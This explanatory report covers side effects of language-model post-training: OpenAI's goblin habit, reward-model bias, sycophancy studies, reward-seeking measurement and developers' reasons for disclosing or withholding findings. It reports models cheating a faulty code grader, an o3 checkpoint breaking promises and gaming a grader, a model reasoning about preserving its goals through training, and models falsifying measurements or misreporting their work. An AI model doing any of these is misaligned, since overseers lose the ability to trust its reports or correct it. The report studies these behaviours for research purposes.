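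That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out whether the habit was spreading, staff tracked how often the model used creature words during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. In the formula, equal score advantages increase the rate of any rare word by nearly the same proportion, so the model changed roughly as it would have if the Nerdy reward had applied everywhere.

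OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which some of the playful answers that earned high rewards mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned them more often. OpenAI then used its models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

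OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees who tried the new model in Codex immediately noticed its references to goblins, and OpenAI added a line to Codex's instructions to suppress them.

Users found that line before they had any explanation for it. OpenAI publishes the code for the command-line version of Codex, which included the instructions for GPT-5.5, released the week before. This line appeared in them twice, with an exception for when the subject was clearly relevant: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". On 28 April Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, posted the line and guessed that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot. His post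 appears in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). Willison (2026) quoted the instruction on his blog the same day, and Wired reported it.

OpenAI did not answer a request for comment that evening, according to Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'*. By then a Google employee, Barron Roth, had posted logs in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 used the word several times in one day. Nick Pash, who works on Codex, replied that this was "indeed one of the reasons" for the line. OpenAI published its full explanation on the 29th.

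OpenAI knew in November that the words had become more common, and by the spring it knew of the link with Nerdy. It does not say when it found the faulty reward. For at least five months it had evidence of a tendency that it did not explain to the public, though there was little urgency because the tendency was only a metaphor. Anyone with access to ChatGPT could have counted its mentions of goblins during that time, but nobody outside OpenAI could have traced them to the Nerdy reward, because that required the answers produced during training and the scores each reward had given them.

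### Judges with a bias

The goblins seem to have had three causes: a reward favoured behaviour nobody intended, the habit spread beyond the setting where that reward applied, and the model's answers were reused as training data. Each can occur without the others, and each leaves different evidence.

One direct way to test a judge for bias is to change one feature of an answer, leave the rest alone and see whether the score changes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates the search for such features. It examined 50 pairs of answers scored by a public reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, proposed reasons for the scores, and used altered answers to rule out incorrect reasons. This left six suspected biases, including preferences for redundant elaboration and for polished or prestigious language. Further training on examples built from these findings made three reward models less susceptible to superficial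 features.

Such biases are common even in good reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that they still had problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, despite earlier work on all three. They also found biases linked to the order of the answers and to the styles of particular models.

OpenAI's audit compared whole answers, which is less exact than changing a single feature. Answers that mentioned goblins may also have been funnier or more relaxed. The Nerdy reward may therefore have favoured playfulness in general, with goblins often appearing in playful answers. Replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in otherwise identical answers would show whether the reward favoured goblins themselves.

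Proving that the judge is biased does not prove that the bias caused a habit in the model. If it did, the habit should grow as the pressure towards reward increases, but only on prompts where the score gap favours it. Shapira and colleagues found this pattern for sycophancy. Retraining the model without the bias would be a stronger test.

Outsiders can rarely do either for a commercial model, so they rely on indirect evidence. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study by Juzek and Ward of 21 words that appear unusually often in scientific abstracts written by GPT-3.5. Comparisons between models pointed to training on human preferences as a plausible contributor, but a small study of people's preferences was inconclusive.

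### Habits that spread beyond their setting

Here the judge may be working as intended, since it is reasonable to reward playful language under a playful prompt. The problem is when the playfulness also appears in answers to tax questions. To detect this, a researcher has to measure the behaviour in settings where training never rewarded it, preferably at several checkpoints, as OpenAI did with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI's curves are good evidence that the behaviour spread, but another reward might also have mildly favoured creature words in ordinary conversations. Repeating the run with the Nerdy reward switched off would rule that out.

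Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced the goblin habit under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on answers that all mentioned goblins, using the same system prompt for every example, and then tested each model under that prompt and others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. Llama mentioned goblins in 60% of answers under the training prompt and 51% under the others, and Qwen did so in 56% and 39%.

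The more distinctive the training prompt, the more closely the behaviour stayed tied to it. The team measured distinctiveness before fine-tuning, by comparing the model's internal activity under each prompt with its activity when there was no system prompt. Across 120 models covering four behaviours and 15 training prompts, the average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Their explanation is that a model has a default character which influences all its others, so training close to the default changes the others too.

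This fits OpenAI's case only in part. A goblin habit taught under a "Playful Mentor" prompt, which sounds much like Nerdy, was 62 percentage points more common under that prompt than under others. That would predict a quirk fairly confined to one prompt. But a large difference in percentage points can occur even when the proportional increase is the same. A word that rises from 1% to 3% in one setting and from 0.01% to 0.03% in another has tripled in both, and OpenAI reported only proportions. Earlier training also matters, and ChatGPT's models go through many stages of it. When the team first taught a model the goblin habit with no system prompt, the sycophancy it later learned under other prompts was less confined to those prompts. The gap between settings fell from 20.7 percentage points to 7.4.

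The spread of a habit is more worrying when the habit is cheating. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen on programming problems using a faulty grader that gave full marks to any program that supplied its own test function, as long as that function ran without an error. After reinforcement learning under a prompt about being a programmer, the model cheated in about 50% of answers. Under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating, it cheated in 54%.

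The usual penalty for diverging from the starting model stopped the cheating but also prevented most of the learning. Accuracy under the training prompt rose from 38.0% to 45.4% without the penalty, but only to 40.7% with it. The team then tried a penalty that applied only when the model had no system prompt. Cheating fell to 0.2% or less under every prompt they tested, and accuracy was 44.2%. Unlike with a penalty aimed at sycophancy alone, a developer would not need to know in advance which bad habit it was trying to contain, although nobody has shown that the method works on models as large as ChatGPT's.

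Training for one trait can also alter another. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks where mistakes matter, and they endorsed false beliefs more often, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks held up, so a developer relying on those would have missed these problems.

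### Old answers as training data

When a developer fine-tunes a new model on an old model's answers, the new model inherits the old one's habits. A habit should stay at about the same rate if the developer uses a random sample of those answers, but it becomes more common if the developer keeps only the highest-scoring ones and the reward favours the habit.

If each round of training starts from a model that has learned to reproduce the last round's answers, the formula gives a sense of how a slight bias adds up. For the pet metaphor, with its advantage of 0.05 and β = 0.1, the share rises from 5% to 8%, then to 12%, 19%, 28%, 39% and 51%. Six rounds with this bias have the same effect as one round with a bias six times as large. The penalty does not prevent this, because it keeps each model close to that round's starting point, which moves from one round to the next.

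Finding a habit in the fine-tuning data does not prove that reused model outputs caused it. OpenAI found "many" examples with goblins in GPT-5.5's data, but did not say how many, or what share would be expected in ordinary writing. A better test would be to fine-tune two copies of the same checkpoint, one on the full data and one on the data without such creatures, and compare them. If the habit persisted in new models after the reward behind it was gone, that would also suggest reuse.

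GPT-5.5 may be an example of the latter, because it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did outside the Nerdy personality, even though OpenAI never offered GPT-5.5 with that personality. But GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI identified the reward, so the reward may have acted on it directly. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, so a drop in goblin mentions in later models would not show whether the reward or the data had been responsible.

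## Which tendencies have been measured, and whether post-training caused them

To find out whether post-training caused a tendency, researchers have to run the same test on the model before and after post-training, and preferably on checkpoints in between. Suppose an assistant agrees with its users' mistakes 60% of the time. If its base model does so 58% of the time, the habit comes almost entirely from pretraining, but if the base model does so 10% of the time, post-training produced most of it.

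Few outsiders can compare the assistants most people use with their base models, because the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not normally release those base models. Most evidence about causes therefore comes from small open models, while many of the best-known measurements come from commercial assistants. Base models are also awkward to test, since they may continue a question with another question instead of answering it. Recent web text probably includes many assistants' answers, so some of what a base model trained on it seems to have learned in pretraining may come from the post-training of older models.

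### Taking the user's side

Researchers have studied sycophancy more than any other side effect. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2023 Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in many commercial assistants, and also found that people and reward models often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer. In most early tests, the user gave a wrong answer to a question whose correct answer was known, and the researcher checked whether the model agreed.

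That approach does not work for personal advice, which has no answer key. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) therefore defined sycophancy more broadly, as excessive protection of the user's self-image. They gave 3,027 requests for advice to eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compared the responses with human answers. The models offered emotional reassurance in 76% of cases, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90%, compared with 60% for people.

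The team also used posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When forum users had blamed the poster, the models judged the poster not at fault 42% of the time on average, with a range of 18% to 65% across models. One person had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins, and GPT-4o praised their intention to clean up. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a similar test in which 11 assistants judged the user not at fault in 51% of cases.

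These figures assume the forum's verdict is correct, but a model's disagreement with Reddit could be justified. To avoid this problem, researchers can rewrite a post from the other party's point of view and ask the model about each version separately. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls siding with both parties the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because no consistent moral judgement can favour both. In an expanded version of Cheng's study, 11 models sided with whoever was asking in 48% of cases.

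Some of that 48% could be leniency. A model that cleared 70% of people at random, whoever was asking, would clear both sides in 49% of conflicts. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) helps to separate leniency from sycophancy. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged an action or opinion independently and also responded to the user who had described it. Their responses to users were systematically more agreeable or more noncommittal than their independent judgements, whereas a model that was equally lenient with everyone would have given the same judgement both times.

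All these studies tested finished assistants, so they show that the tendency exists but not where it came from.

### Why studies of base models disagreed

Researchers who tested base models for sycophancy reached contradictory conclusions. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these studies. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. A year later, a rerun of part of that test on OpenAI's base models showed little or no sycophancy. In 2026, one team reported that small base models abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged, while another reported that base models "barely cave".

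Yao and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the usual measure, which is how often the model changes its answer. That depends both on how strongly the user's suggestion affects the model and on how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. To separate the two, they used multiple-choice questions and read the probability the model gave to each letter, with and without a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B". They defined

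gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with the suggestion

A model can switch to the suggested answer only if the suggestion's push is at least as large as the original gap between the two answers. For example, if a base model starts with a gap of 1 and the suggestion pushes it by 1.5, it changes its answer. If the gap is 6 and the push is 3 after post-training, the model keeps its answer even though the suggestion affects it twice as much. A researcher who counted only changed answers would conclude that post-training had made the model less sycophantic.

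The team ran this test on 13 checkpoints from five families of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using four sets of questions and 40 ways of wording the suggestion. Post-training made the lead of a model's preferred answer over the runner-up two to 20 times as large. That largely explains why post-trained models changed their answers less often than base models when the suggestion came with the question.

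The base models already gave different weight to different sources. A professor's opinion swayed them more than that of a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time", and a user who insisted swayed them more than the professor did. Yao and colleagues picked ten such comparisons and found that they went the same way before and after post-training in 196 of 200 cases. Deference to a claim in the question therefore seems to come from pretraining, although post-training strengthened it considerably in three of the five model families.

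Much of this effect may come from mentioning an option's letter rather than from deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses no answer, moved the models between half as far and just as far as the professor's statement did. A study without that control would count the effect of the mention as sycophancy.

The results were very different when the user objected after the model had answered, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The base models gave up 20% or fewer of their correct answers at almost every level of firmness, and almost none of those they held most firmly. The released models gave up more than half of their loosely held correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. Every post-trained checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than its base model did at the same level of firmness, so post-training appears to be the cause here.

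Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. When "I think the answer is X" accompanied the question, post-trained models switched to X on 12–52% of the questions they had been getting right. When it followed their answer, they switched on 61–100%. OLMo 2 switched on all of its firmest answers but Qwen2.5 on only about a quarter, which suggests that post-training does not necessarily have this result. The Llama 3.1 base model also switched about half the time, however firm its answer had been.

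The conversational result calls for caution. The comparison included only three base models, because OLMo 2's stopped answering with a letter. A base model might also keep its answer because it tends to repeat earlier text, not because it resists pressure. The models answered with single letters and no written reasoning, and the conversations ended after one objection. Tests on larger versions of Llama and Qwen, with up to 72 billion weights, confirmed both the pattern for suggestions in the question and the increase in firmness.

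### Examples or preferences?

Researchers have usually attributed sycophancy to the post-training stages that use people's preferences. Yang and colleagues tested that assumption on three open models whose developers had published a checkpoint from every stage. They used three existing tests of whether a model abandons a correct answer under pushback, whether it adopts the user's opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses.

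| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts under pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
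| Personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that it is probably not the main cause. This does not rule out post-training as a whole, which also includes supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning raised sycophancy in personal advice by 27 to 35 points and agreement with opinions by 8 to 20, but made all three models less likely to abandon a correct answer.

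Base models in Yang's study abandoned correct answers 59–78% of the time, which seems to contradict Yao's finding that base models mostly kept their answers. But Yang's users raised the pressure in four steps, from plain disagreement to a rebuttal with a citation, and another model judged the free-form replies. Base models are also only weakly committed to their answers, so a persuasive argument may change them when a bare "Are you sure?" does not. The two results are compatible if post-training makes models less likely to yield to arguments but more likely to yield to a user's displeasure, though nobody has tested both in one experiment.

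To find out which training data might be responsible, Yang and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers. They checked that strengthening or weakening this pattern changed how sycophantic the models were, then measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. In every model family, the four datasets that activated it most strongly were all from supervised fine-tuning. The team notes that this suggests, but does not prove, that those datasets caused the behaviour. They derived the pattern from opinion questions where the agreeing and disagreeing answers differed by a single letter, so it may not capture the reassuring tone that matters in personal advice.

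Who is responsible for sycophancy depends partly on which training stage causes it. If it comes mainly from supervised fine-tuning, developers cannot blame the public's taste for flattery, because they choose the examples used in that stage. Shapira and colleagues' account of how a reward amplifies agreement still applies to the later stages, but those stages may start with a model that already agrees too much.

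### Confidence, variety and warmth

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time, and overconfident if fewer are right. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the released models typically gave their chosen answer a probability between 89% and 100%, well above the share they got right. Post-training had changed their accuracy by only a few points on three of the four question sets and by up to 17 points on the fourth, so confidence rose far more than accuracy.

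The team says it measured firmness, not calibration, which would require grouping the answers by probability and counting how many in each group were right. Earlier work that they cite, including a 2023 report from OpenAI, found that post-training worsens the calibration of base models on multiple-choice questions. The before-and-after comparison makes post-training the likely cause. But users see a model's wording rather than its probabilities, and a model can write "definitely" when its probabilities are modest. Overconfident wording therefore needs its own test, particularly since Fein and colleagues found a bias towards overconfidence in reward models.

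Stronger preferences also make a model's responses less varied. With two possible answers, a logit gap of 1 gives the preferred answer a probability of 73%, and two separate responses will match 61% of the time. With a gap of 5, the probability rises to 99.3% and the match rate to 98.7%. This does no harm when there is one right answer, but it matters when many people ask for a story or a business idea.

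The formula for reinforcement learning shows how variety could disappear there too. Suppose a model suggests ten names for a bakery equally often, and one of them scores 0.3 higher than the rest. With β = 0.1, training multiplies that name's odds by about 20, so its share rises from 10% to 69%, even though people would choose it over any one of the others only 57% of the time. This can happen even if the raters make no mistakes, because the objective rewards the favourite every time and does not reward offering something different. Measuring how much variety real assistants lose takes many free-form answers to the same request from both the base model and the assistant, and the letter probabilities in Yao's study cannot replace those answers.

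The evidence about cause is more direct for warmth, because Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher did the training themselves. Their experiment, described earlier, shows that training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate, but not how much of any commercial assistant's error rate is due to such training. A developer could find out by training a second version of its assistant without the warmth and comparing the error rates. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* found that a user's emotions can also make a model more sycophantic, even without warmth training.

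### Working for the grader

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to work out which answers its grader, the program or model that scores them, will score highly. This tendency, called reward-seeking, is hard to detect. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that tries to do what the developer intends.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. They fine-tune the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers that treat the belief as fact. Stating the belief in a prompt does not work well because the model may suspect a test, as GPT-5.5 did.

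A single belief would leave the result ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in code and starts using them, it may have inferred that users like them too. The team therefore trains two copies with opposite beliefs. One learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, and the other learns the reverse. Then

grader gap = (rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the leadership prefers them)

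A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The same method works with users in place of the leadership, or with an invented European regulation as a control.

The team tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which it had trained to please the grader, users and the leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it measured the version trained to please users as slightly favouring the grader. The team attributes this partly to weak training of that version and partly to the original model's preference for the grader. The method may therefore overstate how much a model favours the grader at any given point, but a constant bias would not explain an increase during training.

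Højmark and colleagues took four checkpoints from a run in which OpenAI trained its o3 model for capabilities, without safety training, and made 36 fine-tuned copies of each. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than the earlier ones. Their behaviour changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and the leadership, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become better at learning from documents.

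The most serious result comes from a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but cannot finish the task without it. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted finished tasks, it did so 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high under the first pair of beliefs early in training, and 68 times as high late in training. The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it had read any of the documents, so the difference came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty.

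The differences between checkpoints from one run are good evidence that reinforcement learning increased the tendency, though the increase was clear on only two of the team's four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. The earliest checkpoint had already undergone some reinforcement learning, so the study cannot show how the model behaved before it. The figures also don't apply to the released version of o3, because OpenAI gave that model safety training.

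A second line of evidence comes from models that the non-profit Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one feature of coding style, the average grader gap was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, in line with Redwood's view that this model had learned the cheating less thoroughly. Learning to exploit one kind of grader apparently makes a model more sensitive to graders in general.

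Reward-seeking is sometimes visible in a model's written reasoning. A late o3 checkpoint was asked for a random odd number, noticed stray text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. But by the end of the capabilities training, some of this reasoning was so elaborate that OpenAI staff struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training or in a safety test.

Models may also consider how training will change them. In October 2026 Apollo reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, sometimes reasons unprompted about how its conduct in training will shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad ones. The LessWrong forum post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* notes that some models describe their successors as future versions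 of themselves. Protecting goals differs from reward-seeking because a model might accept a lower score to keep its goals. These observations do not show how often such reasoning changes a model's behaviour, or which part of training produced it.

### What developers report

System cards now report some of these tendencies. xAI's card for Grok 4 gives the sycophancy rate described earlier. OpenAI had Apollo Research test GPT-5 before release for its card, and *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that the model sometimes falsified measurements and broke explicit promises, though less often than o3. Neither result is much evidence about whether post-training caused the behaviour, because xAI gives a single score for a finished model and Apollo compared two models that had both gone through post-training.

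According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that software monitoring the model's internal activity during training found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled reinforcement learning episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's shorter account of its study, notes that a model can be aware of a grader without working for it. The card for Fable 5 comes closer to showing that a model works for the grader. It reports that the model distinguished internally between training tasks that were easier and harder to exploit, and that this distinction grew as training went on. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

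## Why a developer may not report what its model does

Developers know more than anyone else about how their models behave, because they have the checkpoints, the reward signals and the records of what users say. An argument from incentives suggests that they will still report less than they could. It has four premises:

1. Finding a tendency takes staff time and can delay a launch.
2. Reporting it can cost the developer sales, reputation or a lawsuit.
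3. Most of the benefit goes to others, such as users, researchers and competitors.
4. Saying nothing rarely brings a penalty.

Suppose a test costs a developer $1 million in work and delay, and has a 10% chance of revealing a harmful tendency. Catching the tendency before launch would save the developer $2 million and spare its users $30 million in harm. The expected saving is $200,000 for the developer and $3.2 million for the developer and its users combined. The test is worth running overall, but the developer would expect to lose $800,000 by running it. These figures are invented, so the strength of the argument depends on the evidence for each premise.

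In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), Apollo Research gives its impression that the teams responsible for correcting models' behaviour are already very rushed. These teams study training mainly to fix problems with capability and usability, and may have no product reason to look for a tendency that is hard to see in the finished model. Apollo is writing about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because it plans to carry out such assessments itself. OpenAI's experience with flattery is better evidence, because much of that evidence comes from OpenAI itself.

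### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. In its account of 2 May 2025, OpenAI says that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

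OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

OpenAI ran its usual A/B test of the new version with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the good A/B results. It later said this was "the wrong call".

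A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), adds to this account and partly conflicts with it. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said users of the new version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

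OpenAI wrote in its post that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. This and the account of the Slack discussion could both be accurate if the discussion did not count as testing. But someone who read only the post would not learn that a team had identified the problem by name before the launch.

OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April without announcing it in advance. The 25 April entry in its *Model Release Notes* mentions "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Neither mentioned the testers' doubts.

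Users complained almost immediately. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to replace the update with an earlier version.

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. It was probably more balanced than HH, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too flattering. OpenAI did not want to restore an earlier version because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

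### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, block a launch even when A/B results were good. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The best evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its launch is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about the work it had done. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that it was better than GPT-6 Astra at persisting with difficult tasks but less honest about which steps it had taken.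 OpenAI gave up an improvement in performance because of a problem with behaviour. It was also under pressure over a series of security incidents that summer, so the promise of 2025 may not have been the main reason for the decision.

OpenAI has mostly kept its promise to announce small updates. Its release notes record changes as minor as a reduction in teaser phrases like "You'll never believe…" in March 2026. But they omit some updates, including the deployment of a version of o4-mini. On 6 June 2025, five weeks after the promise, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing this version, which it had deployed less than a week earlier, because its monitoring software had flagged more content.

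A second gap concerns how long GPT-5.2 thinks before answering. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time for two settings and accidentally reduced it for a third, "Extended", which users choose when they want more thorough reasoning. Extended users got less thinking time for over three weeks, and the notes list the change only under 4 February, the day OpenAI corrected the mistake.

The record on limitations is weaker. Two entries from June 2025 list limitations. No later entry up to August 2026 has a section on them, though some link to longer posts. OpenAI does sometimes publish the drawbacks of an update. When it made GPT-6 Luna less flattering in October 2026, it reported that factual errors had increased.

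It is harder to tell whether sycophancy tests are now part of every launch. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, as such tests should encourage. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had also promised a choice of personalities. The company delivered them, including Nerdy, the source of the goblins.

The commercial pressure behind the decision to launch HH continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

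### Not looking, and concealing

OpenAI's main failure before the launch was that it had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, despite having reason to suspect the problem. Cost is a poor excuse, since Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI was already working on its own tests but had not given them enough priority.

Weak incentives to test don't fully explain this case, because OpenAI also had a positive reason to launch HH. The model's flattery registered as an improvement on the company's measures of success and probably helped it win the A/B test. More A/B testing of the same kind would therefore have strengthened the case for the wrong version.

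It can be safer for a developer not to test for a tendency than to find one and hide it. A developer that finds a tendency has to fix it, report it or hide it, and hiding it leaves messages and test results that employees can leak and courts can demand. A developer that never runs the test has no results to hide. A law that punishes only companies that knew about a problem therefore gives them a reason not to test for it.

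The evidence of concealment is weaker, and mostly concerns what OpenAI left out of its explanations. OpenAI cited declining use when it retired GPT-4o in February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites Wall Street Journal reporting that officials had said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. Both reasons may have been genuine, but the company gave users only the less embarrassing one.

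### What reporting costs

OpenAI's admissions about sycophancy did not visibly hurt ChatGPT's growth. The service had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI published its first post in April 2025 and 800 million by November, though it might have grown faster without the episode. Fixing a tendency may harm a developer more than admitting it. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o had helped ChatGPT make large gains in daily users, and when OpenAI tried to replace it in August 2025, the backlash was so strong that the company restored it for paying customers.

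Disclosure can also create legal risk. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had no launch test for sycophancy as a sign that it released a ChatGPT update prematurely. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena for records on subjects including sycophancy. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) cites OpenAI's post explaining the update as background. A plaintiff's lawyer could use the same post, and would have less evidence to draw on if OpenAI had published only a short apology.

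Not disclosing a model's behaviour also carries legal risk. Florida sued OpenAI the same month, alleging that it had concealed serious safety risks while marketing ChatGPT to children and vulnerable people, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). By then OpenAI also faced at least 18 related lawsuits in a coordinated California proceeding. These are allegations, and most of the cases concern suicide and other severe harm. The lawsuits give developers good reason to disclose dangers of that kind, but little reason to report less severe problems, such as a model's overconfidence about tax law.

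Competitors learned for free from OpenAI's post that a reward based on thumbs-up ratings can make a model sycophantic, and users learned to be more careful with the model's praise. OpenAI gained some goodwill, but outsiders cannot check a developer's report, so they trust even an honest one less than it deserves. Apollo Research makes this point about claims that a model was safe throughout training, which rest on private records.

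### When silence should count as bad news

Economic theory gives a reason to expect developers to disclose more than they do. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers may voluntarily reveal even unflattering facts, because buyers will assume the worst about any seller that keeps quiet.

Suppose models have a quality score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. Each developer knows its model's score and can prove it at no cost, and buyers pay according to the quality they expect. If nobody publishes, buyers expect a score of 50, so every developer with a score above 50 gains by publishing. Buyers then know that the silent developers score below 50 and expect 25 from them. Developers above 25 then publish, and the expected score of the rest falls to 12.5. This continues until buyers assume that a silent developer's score is 0, so even a developer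 with a score of 2 gains by publishing.

The result depends on buyers knowing that the seller has the information. Ronald Dye analysed what happens when they do not, in 1985. Let u be the share of developers that have not tested their models and cannot prove it. A developer that has tested publishes if its score is above some threshold t and otherwise stays silent. At the threshold, publishing and silence pay equally well, so t must equal the average quality of all the silent developers:

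t = [50u + (1 − u)(t/100)(t/2)] / [u + (1 − u)(t/100)]

The first term on top is for developers that have not tested, whose average quality is 50. The second is for those that have tested and are hiding scores between 0 and t, whose average is t/2. The solution is

t = 100 × √u / (1 + √u)

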